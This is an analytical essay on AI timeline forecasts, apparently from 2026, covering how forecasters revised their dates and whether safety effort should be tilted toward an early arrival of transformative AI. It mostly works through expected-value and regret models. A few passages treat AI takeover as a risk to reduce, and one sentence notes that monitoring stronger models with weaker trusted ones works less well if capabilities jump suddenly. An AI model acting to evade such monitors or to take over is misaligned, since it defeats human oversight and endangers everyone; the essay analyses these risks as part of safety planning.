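Ord thinks it is reasonable to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil into a single distribution by averaging the probabilities that each person gives to the same period. In the example below, the early forecaster has Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, rounded. The late forecaster is imaginary, with a median 20 years away, about where Erdil's was at the time. For simplicity, both forecast the same event.

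| | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 27% | 75% | 90% |
| Late forecaster | 5% | 25% | 58% |
| Equal weight to each | 16% | 50% | 74% |
| Three times the weight to the early forecaster | 22% | 63% | 82% |
| Three times the weight to the late forecaster | 11% | 38% | 66% |

Combining the two forecasters' probability distributions with equal weights gives a median of 10 years. Averaging their medians, 4 and 20 years, would have given 12 years but would not have shown how likely an earlier or later arrival is.

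If each forecaster thinks the other is just as likely to be right, the late forecaster should raise their estimate for the next three years from 5% to 16%, and the early forecaster should raise the chance of waiting more than 25 years from 10% to 26%. Most of the 16% comes from the early forecast. Even someone who trusts the late forecaster three times as much as the early one should give the next three years about an 11% chance, more than double the late forecaster's own estimate.

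### How well forecasters have done

A good forecasting record could justify more confidence than Ord allows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

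| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
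| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

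Most of these misses have the same cause, which is that the faster trend continued, so they are closer to one large error than to the five separate ones the table suggests. Forecasters were also right about the wider economy. An older analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, found a similar split. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

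Other forecasts seem more accurate than those Todd scored. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%. Respondents were most clearly wrong about Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

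Some forecasts looked out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had already measured a model at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

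### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made enough numerical predictions for others to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the change the scenario predicted, and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the figure was closer to 75%.

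The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to software research was well below the prediction, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

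The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging all the predictions individually would have given 75% in February, and the median prediction was at 84%. In August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%, after dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping the SWE-bench result, one of the worst misses, probably raised the average.

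The scenario's predictions are much less accurate for real work than for benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario implies task lengths 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

Whether 75% is a good result depends on what the scenario represented. The group expected reality to be slower than the scenario. When it came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". At 75% of the pace, events that the scenario places in mid-2027 would happen in spring 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out, and about three years earlier than Lifland's.

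### How the dates moved

The group has also recorded how its own forecasts have changed. The table gives median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, taken from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates. Kokotajlo and Lifland now use "AGI" to mean TED-AI. The early entries are rough, and Kokotajlo's for 2018 is a guess based on other figures he gave.

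| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028, across the group | 35 to 65% before 2028, across the group |

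The dates moved later during 2025 because progress was slower than in the scenario and because the group corrected its forecasting model. They moved earlier in 2026 because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected and new models had kept to the faster trend, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. So the date moved partly because his judgment about what the measurements meant had changed.

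Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to raise a probability next month, they have reason to raise it today. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way, whether earlier or later, would have been one in 16. This suggests that Lifland was reacting too slowly. Since then the group has moved in both directions, which is a better sign. But Kokotajlo's median has now gone from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back, and anyone planning around it would have changed plans several times. All of those dates fall inside the 80% interval he gave in early 2026.

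One wrong input can spoil a careful forecast. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier model by Cotra and Davidson. They came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement.

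### What the surprise in November implies

The AI Futures Project had become more confident shortly before its largest surprise. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast extrapolated from three measures: METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

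| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval for this threshold covers little more than three years, so Ord's point that experts' own forecasts are wide no longer applies to him here. His two colleagues used the same model but allowed far more for the possibility that it was wrong. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025 and was glad he had when the earlier model turned out to be too fast.

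Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-times speed-up from METR's report. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of this. Suppose someone in August was 80% sure of the model, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 30% chance of a speed-up this large. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would cut their confidence in the model to about 35%. The surprise is a reason to expect automated research sooner, if the 1.7 figure is right, but also to distrust any precise new date from the same model.

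### Whether the forecasters are really equals

Ord's argument treats the forecasters as peers with separate insights, but some of them influence one another. Lifland says he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that AI's contribution to coding was doubling about every three and a half months, but in August Kokotajlo estimated five months because he deferred in part to Lifland and Greenblatt.

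Agreement among forecasters is less informative when they share influences. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), their average is only as reliable as that of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent forecasters. Counting how many people hold a view is a poor way to choose the weights when those people talk to each other. Similar dates from one circle should also narrow the range less, which supports a broad distribution. But dismissing the circle's views is risky too. In 2021 Lifland discounted the views of people working on AI safety because they seemed likely to favour early dates, and ended up with a median of 2060.

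Todd's scores favour company leaders and the AI Futures Project over superforecasters, so it is reasonable to give early dates some extra weight. But 18 months is a short record, and someone who always expected fast progress would have done well in it without any special insight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, though these rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.

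Even relying entirely on company leaders, the group with the best recent scores, leaves a wide range of dates. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027. If events take one to three times as long as company leaders predict, as Todd found over short periods, such AI could arrive any time from now until the early 2030s.

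### Whether people overreacted in November

Tadepalli calls the revisions after METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". The timing gives this some support, because OpenAI's survey of its researchers came out in the same month and implied a much smaller speed-up, which should have moved forecasts part of the way back.

Mowshowitz instead thinks the change was so large because many people were making up for earlier failures to revise their dates, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this pace of progress for months. Both accounts imply that people moved their dates further in November than that month's evidence alone could justify. They differ on whether the old dates were right, and Todd's scores give some support to Mowshowitz, since most forecasters had been too slow.

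### How far the autumn evidence narrows the range

The new evidence is most directly relevant to when AI will automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as a strong reason to expect that automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, each round of improvement must boost the next by enough, and a faster pace today is only indirect evidence that it will.

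For a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), several close observers now put much of their probability on the next two or three years. Their estimates have narrowed, but they rely heavily on one company's data, and Tadepalli disputes the size of the speed-up. For AI that outperforms experts in every field, forecasts still range from 2027 to 2040 or later. The range is widest for transformative AI because its date also depends on how quickly AI acquires data, machinery and authority outside the laboratory, which METR did not study.

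More evidence may not steadily narrow the range of plausible dates, because AI capabilities get harder to measure as models improve. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts about 12 hours with 50% reliability, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A large change in the chance of reaching one threshold can produce a smaller change in the chance of reaching another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the autumn evidence raises someone's estimate of the chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 from 20% to 60%, and that they think such a system would have a 30% chance of transforming the world within two years. Their estimate of the chance of a transformation through this route by the end of 2030 rises from 6% to 18%. If they also accept Davidson's moderate update and raise the 30% to 40%, it rises to 24%. That is four times their original estimate,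 but they should still think it more likely that the transformation will come later or by a slower route.

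## The argument for hedging against an early arrival

Someone who thinks dangerous AI will probably arrive late may still do more good by preparing for it to arrive early. If it comes early, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra bit of work could make more difference. This argument developed in reply to an older one, that people should put off most specific preparation until they understand the threat better.

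### The case for waiting

Ord made the case for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between causes. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the biggest risk, that a different part of AI safety mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She did nothing wrong given what she knew, but she could have achieved more by working later. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help.

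Ord also described four reasons to start early. The first is course setting, because a movement that trains the wrong specialists wastes more effort the longer it does so. The second is self-improvement, since someone who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than someone who gets it at 50. The third is growth. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. The fourth is serial depth, meaning that some work must be done in stages, each after the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

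Money, influence and supporters suffer less from nearsightedness than specialised research, because people can redirect them as they learn more. Ord guessed that specialised research done now might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, whereas work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended concentrating on growth, training and strategy for the next decade and leaving most specialised research until afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real or would make the subject academically respectable.

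This advice relied on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. If most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, a decade of preparation would leave at least 15 years for the research. But it would be a poor plan if AI arrived before the preparation was finished.

### What changes when the date is uncertain

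Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted Ord's reasons but took the uncertainty about the date more seriously. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows when the problem will need a solution.
2. If the date is early, people will have done less work on the problem in total, because they will have had fewer years and because fewer of them will have joined in.
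3. Work on the problem has diminishing returns, so each further unit achieves less than the one before.

An extra unit of work therefore achieves more in the early scenario, so that scenario deserves more effort than its probability alone suggests. Suppose people will do 100 researcher-years if AI comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. One more researcher-year adds 1% to the early total but only 0.1% to the late one. If the benefit depends on the percentage added, the extra year does ten times as much good in the early scenario, so it is worth devoting to that scenario even if it is only a ninth as likely as the late one.

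Many people who are now children will be able to work on risks that arrive late, but only people already working can do anything about those that arrive early.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years (by 2035) and "later" as the 50 years after that. Most of the dates forecasters now argue about fall in his early period. He chose the cut-off because he thought the best strategies differed on either side of it, but the argument works the same way with any other cut-off.

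### Where the logarithm comes from

To turn the argument into a calculation, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how fast returns diminish, which he had worked on in an earlier post about problems of unknown difficulty. People can roughly estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, but not the effort needed to solve a research problem that might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. Cotton-Barratt assumed that such a problem has a fixed difficulty, so people solve it once their total effort reaches that level and get nothing before then. If they cannot guess even the order of magnitude of the difficulty, a reasonable starting point is to treat a difficulty between 100 and 1,000 as being as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000.

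If *a* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *b* the highest, the chance that a total effort of *x* solves the problem is

ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

With *a* at 100 and *b* at 100,000, raising total effort from 100 to 1,000 adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. Every doubling adds about 10 points. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve:

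1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*))

With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the amount of work already done, so an extra unit is worth a tenth as much when people have already done ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt also applied logarithmic returns to whole research fields, where people work on many problems at once.

To compare early and late work, multiply the slope by the probability of each scenario and by how relevant today's work would be to it. This second adjustment allows for Ord's nearsightedness. The value of an extra unit of early work, divided by the value of an extra unit of late work, is then

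(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>late</sub>) × (*n*<sub>early</sub> / *n*<sub>late</sub>) × (*r*<sub>late</sub> / *r*<sub>early</sub>)

where *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is the relevance of present work and *r* is the total effort people will have made by the time they need a solution. The last ratio has late on top because a larger total makes each extra unit less valuable. In the slides of a later talk, Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, shortened the formula to the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. Leverage means how much good a unit of effort does if the scenario turns out to be the real one, so it combines relevance and total effort.

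### What the estimates gave in 2015

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
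| Work already done, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The researchers thought an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as a late one, but by this estimate an extra unit of early work was about three times as valuable.

This calculation, which I will call the direct model, assumes that work done today does not change how much other people do later.

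Ord had argued that growth was one of the main benefits of working early, so Cotton-Barratt built a second model, the growth model. Unlike the first, it assumes that all work attracts more work, and that the total grows exponentially until the solution is needed.

Suppose people have already done *h* units of work. One more unit today makes the total larger by a fraction 1/*h*, and if everything grows at the same rate, the total stays larger by that fraction in every later year. With logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls. The total effort at the deadline therefore drops out of the formula, and the work already done takes its place:

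(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>late</sub>) × (*h*<sub>late</sub> / *h*<sub>early</sub>)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, which he had designed to err in opposite directions. The inputs were also very uncertain. In the direct model, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the case for doing more early work was weak but serious. An unusually good opportunity in either scenario would often be better than a typical one in the other.

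He also suspected that people would neglect early scenarios by default, because they hate looking silly. If an early arrival has a 1% chance, in most of the other 99% of cases it will look in hindsight as if the chance had been close to zero. Few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. But people also like problems that are close and concrete, which could draw too many of them to early scenarios.

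### The same models with present-day numbers

The inputs below are illustrative. "Early" means by the end of 2029, and "late" means from 2030 to 2051. In the previous section, giving an early and a late forecaster equal weight produced an average chance of 16% within three years and 74% within 25. That leaves 58% for the late period, so the probability ratio is 0.28. Relevance stays at 1.5, and people have so far done equal amounts of work for each scenario.

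Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If total effort grows by 20% a year, and AI arrives after two years in the early scenario and 12 in the late one, total effort when AI arrives will be 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2, times as large in the late scenario as in the early one.

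| Inputs | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| Effort grows by 10% a year | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| Effort grows by 25% a year | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| People have already done twice as much early work as late work | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Early and late arrival are equally likely | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Early work has a one-in-three chance of finishing in time | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A result above 1 favours early work. In the direct model, the result stays slightly above 1 with either slow growth or an existing tilt towards early work, but falls to about 0.5 with both.

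The choice of model matters more than most of the inputs. If the total probability of arrival by 2051 stays at 74%, the direct model favours early work whenever the chance of an early arrival is above about 7%, while the growth model favours it only above 37%. Between those figures, the answer depends on what kind of work a person does. Someone who fixes a security flaw contributes directly and should lean towards the early scenario. A teacher whose students will later teach others contributes mainly through growth, and should lean towards the late one.

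This disagreement does not matter for some forecasters. Someone who thinks AI will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2029 would favour early work in both models, provided that people have not already done much more early work than late work. For that person, any hedge would be against a late arrival.

### Four ideas that people call hedging

In an essay for Forethought, Ord describes hedging as focusing somewhat more on early arrival than the raw probabilities warrant. People also use the word for other ideas, which can lead to different decisions. Suppose a government has three plans, with the following invented benefits.

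| Plan | Benefit if AI arrives early | Benefit if AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Split the effort | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Prepare only for late arrival | 0 | 8 | 10 |

In finance, hedging usually means reducing the spread of outcomes. An exporter who expects payment in dollars might fix the exchange rate in advance, giving up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss. Splitting the effort has the smallest spread, with a benefit of 7 if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. But if early arrival has a 10% chance, the expected benefit is 6.1 for splitting and 7.2 for preparing only for late arrival. A company might accept a lower average to avoid bankruptcy. It is harder to see why a government should accept fewer lives saved on average to make the number more predictable.

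Cotton-Barratt argues for tilting by marginal value, which means moving effort to wherever the next unit has the highest expected benefit. The argument does not depend on risk aversion. In the table, splitting effort between early and late arrival has the highest expected benefit when the chance of early arrival is between 22% and 57%. Below that range the government should prepare only for late arrival, and above it only for early arrival.

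The strong form of the precautionary principle is to guard against a grave threat without waiting for good evidence of how likely it is. Applied to early AI, it would favour the first plan, which does most good if the threat is real. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines a common argument of this kind. On this argument, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the results could be terrible. If it arrives in 2050, people who prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for trained staff and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

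Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending. It also understates the downsides of preparing too soon. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. Diminishing returns limit how far marginal value can justify shifting resources toward an early arrival, but the precautionary principle has no built-in limit.

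The remaining rule is to minimize the worst regret. Regret is the gap between the result a person gets and the best they could have had in the same scenario. Preparing only for late arrival has a regret of 10 if AI arrives early, because the best plan would have produced 10 and this one produces nothing. Splitting never has a regret above 3, so the rule selects it. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when people disagree about them. But it gives the same answer whether early arrival has a 50% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, so somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

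Climate economists have found a way to limit that problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 models from the published literature and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them. Within each model, where probabilities are available, it uses expected values. A planner could treat AI timelines similarly by calculating each plan's expected benefit under each forecaster's distribution and using regret only to compare plans across forecasters.

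### Whether early work can finish in time

Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes that the early scenario leaves enough time to succeed. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the assumption of logarithmic returns fails when a problem requires a known minimum amount of work. Suppose a solution requires 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unknown amount of research. If people can do only 400 units before an early deadline, one more unit achieves nothing, however few people are working on the problem. Work that must be done in stages can have the same effect, because hiring more people does not help if they must all wait for an earlier stage to finish.

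Nobody knows how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research, which reduces the danger of every later model. A short delay adds a lot of protection if safety research is productive but little if it is not, and the same is presumably true of extra researchers.

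This objection is strong against slow projects but weaker against work with immediate effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the arrival of very capable AGI before 2030 as plausible. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AGI came early. Such measures might be less thorough than those another decade of research would produce.

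People also have options besides research. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers the problems that would remain even if people could make AI pursue the goals they intended. If AI comes too soon for direct research to solve them, people could pause the most advanced development, or build human-level AI assistants first and use them to help. A pause would postpone the deadline itself, a possibility that Cotton-Barratt's models leave out.

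Money may also be less useful than experienced people in a very early scenario. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than funding, since there would be little time to start projects or train staff. A funder should therefore use a lower relevance ratio than a researcher who can start work immediately. Sarma and colleagues note that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. They call this a reason for urgency, but urgency helps only with preparation that people can speed up.

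### How much rests on guesses

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave estimates of the probability ratio that differed by a factor of ten, even after discussing the question. The value of early work is proportional to this ratio, so an estimate that is three times too high makes early work look three times as valuable as it is.

Decision-makers can rely less on guesses by working out how unlikely early arrival would have to be to change their decision. With the other 2015 medians unchanged, early work is better in the direct model unless late arrival is more than 15 times as likely as early arrival. If AI is certain to arrive in one of the two periods, the break-even chance of early arrival is about 6%. Someone whose estimates range from 10 to 40% can therefore choose early work under the direct model without settling on a number. In the growth model the break-even chance is 25%, so the same person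 would need a better estimate. Both break-even chances are large enough that the argument does not depend on a tiny probability of a vast loss.

Averaging guesses about total effort can also understate the value of extra work. The value of an extra unit depends on 1/*r*, so Cotton-Barratt says to average 1/*r* rather than *r*. Suppose early effort is equally likely to total 1 unit or 10. The average total is 5.5, which would make an extra unit worth 0.18. But the average of 1/1 and 1/10 is 0.55, three times as much, because most of the value comes from the case where others have done very little. Uncertainty about how much others will do raises the value of extra work in both scenarios, and raises it more in the less certain one.

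### When a hedge becomes a bet

Hedging against early arrival can go too far and become a bet on one date. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, both scenarios are equally difficult, and effort has logarithmic returns. A group has 100 units of effort to divide, and other people will put 20 units into the early scenario and 200 into the late one. The best division makes the next unit equally valuable in both scenarios, which happens when total effort is proportional to the probabilities, with 64 units for early arrival and 256 for late. The group should therefore put 44 units into the early scenario, more than twice the 20 that the probability alone would suggest.

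If the group put 90 units into early work instead, the next unit of late work would be about twice as valuable as the next unit of early work. The group would be acting as though it knew AI would come soon.

Several groups can make this mistake together, betting on the early scenario when each meant only to hedge, even if each gets its own calculation right. If three groups of this size each put in 44 units without allowing for the others, the early scenario receives 152 units in total, when the right total would be 104.

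Ord suspects that something similar may have happened among people who work on AI risk. In the essay for Forethought, he urges governments, academics and civil society to do more about early arrival, but thinks specialists already hedge strongly against it and may be betting on it. He is unsure because nobody can see everything the field is doing. Both models partly support his concern, since the value of early work falls as more people do it. They do not show that the field has gone too far, particularly if the evidence from November has made early arrival more likely.

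It would be a mistake to cancel every slow project as a hedge against an early arrival. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and in early 2026 he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. Even if a book that comes too late is worth nothing, that chance reduces the project's expected value by only about 20%.

Betting on an early arrival can also damage preparation for a late one. Cotton-Barratt warned that if early work became too prominent and seemed to predict confidently that AI was coming soon, people might stop listening when it didn't arrive. He thought advocates could guard against this, presumably by stating the probability along with the date.

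### Officials who choose a convenient date

Governments are more likely to make the opposite mistake, like the mayor in Ord's volcano example who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption. If an evacuation plan would save 900 people in an eruption, its expected benefit is 180 lives, so the mayor should prepare one.

The same reasoning does not require the mayor to abandon the town for good, which would also mean choosing one credible outcome and ignoring the rest. Even choosing the most likely outcome can be a mistake. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the most likely period was the next US presidential term, but an official who planned only for that term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

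Waiting for the experts to agree is also risky. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only crude emergency measures will be possible. Sarma and colleagues suggest using different assumptions about timing for different policies. For security against dangerous AI capabilities, they recommend planning for the earlier plausible dates, because it is much worse to lack the means to test AI when they are needed than to build them too soon. Governments can help displaced workers as job losses appear, but they need years to pass the necessary laws and set up the programmes, so they would have to start that work before the losses begin.

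## Whether effort does more good if AI arrives early or late

Cotton-Barratt argued for early work because few people will have had time to do any if AI arrives soon. But leverage also depends on how much danger there is to remove, what the effort can achieve and what kind of future it would save. Leverage is separate from probability, so a lifeboat has high leverage in a shipwreck even if shipwrecks are rare.

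In a research note that Forethought published in January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared the leverage of three scenarios, leaving aside how likely each was. In each scenario, AI companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of a different year.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, but China has a substantial chance | The US or China, about equally likely |
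| Society | Much as in early 2026, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI | A decade of experience with AI at least as good as today's | AI is part of most economic and social life |
| Progress after automation | Very fast | Slower | Probably slower still |

### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Taylor separate preventing an AI takeover from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover. They give each its own formula:

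takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

The value scale runs from 0, for a future after a takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% and a future without takeover would be worth 0.2. Cutting takeover risk by five percentage points adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to expected value. Raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.05, perhaps by making coups harder, adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. A project that did both would add 0.0425, slightly more than the sum of 0.04, because the higher value would also apply to the added chance of avoiding takeover.

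Each kind of work is worth more when the other problem is more likely to be solved. Humanity gains little from preventing an AI takeover if a dictator then rules forever, or from improving institutions if AI soon overthrows them.

### Reasons to expect more leverage early

Effort to prevent AI takeover may do more good if AI arrives early, partly because the problem would be more neglected. With more years of warning, governments and philanthropists will probably spend more on it, and they may solve it without much further help.

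The risk of takeover is probably also higher if AI arrives early, so there is more risk to remove. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones and help train them, which works less well if capabilities jump suddenly. But MacAskill and Taylor see one reason early AI might be safer, which is that today's models learn from human writing and so may absorb human values more easily than a system trained from scratch to win strategy games.

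People who work on AI safety also have unusual access to the leading companies, and many work there. They can get these companies to adopt new safety methods and listen to unfashionable concerns, such as whether AI systems can suffer. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and even less over a Chinese one.

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the near future is easier to predict. If AI arrives soon, people already know roughly which companies will build it and how. Delaney also thinks it is easier to switch from preparing for early AI to preparing for late AI than the reverse, because people who prepare for an early arrival that doesn't happen still have time to make a new plan. The exception is work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

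### Reasons to expect more leverage late

Resources that grow by 10 to 25% a year, as the effective altruism movement's have, would multiply by between 2 and 6 over eight more years, and by between 6 and 56 over 18. The higher figures assume that growth stays rapid throughout. Other people's resources will grow too, and because returns diminish, each unit will then achieve less. If a donor's money triples while total spending on the problem grows sixfold, the donor's money will achieve about half as much as it would have at the start.

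Funders may also have better things to buy later. Training researchers and setting up organisations takes years. If human-level AI systems were available and under control for long enough, a funder could pay to run thousands of them on safety research at once, all equally skilled. Slower progress after automation would lengthen this period.

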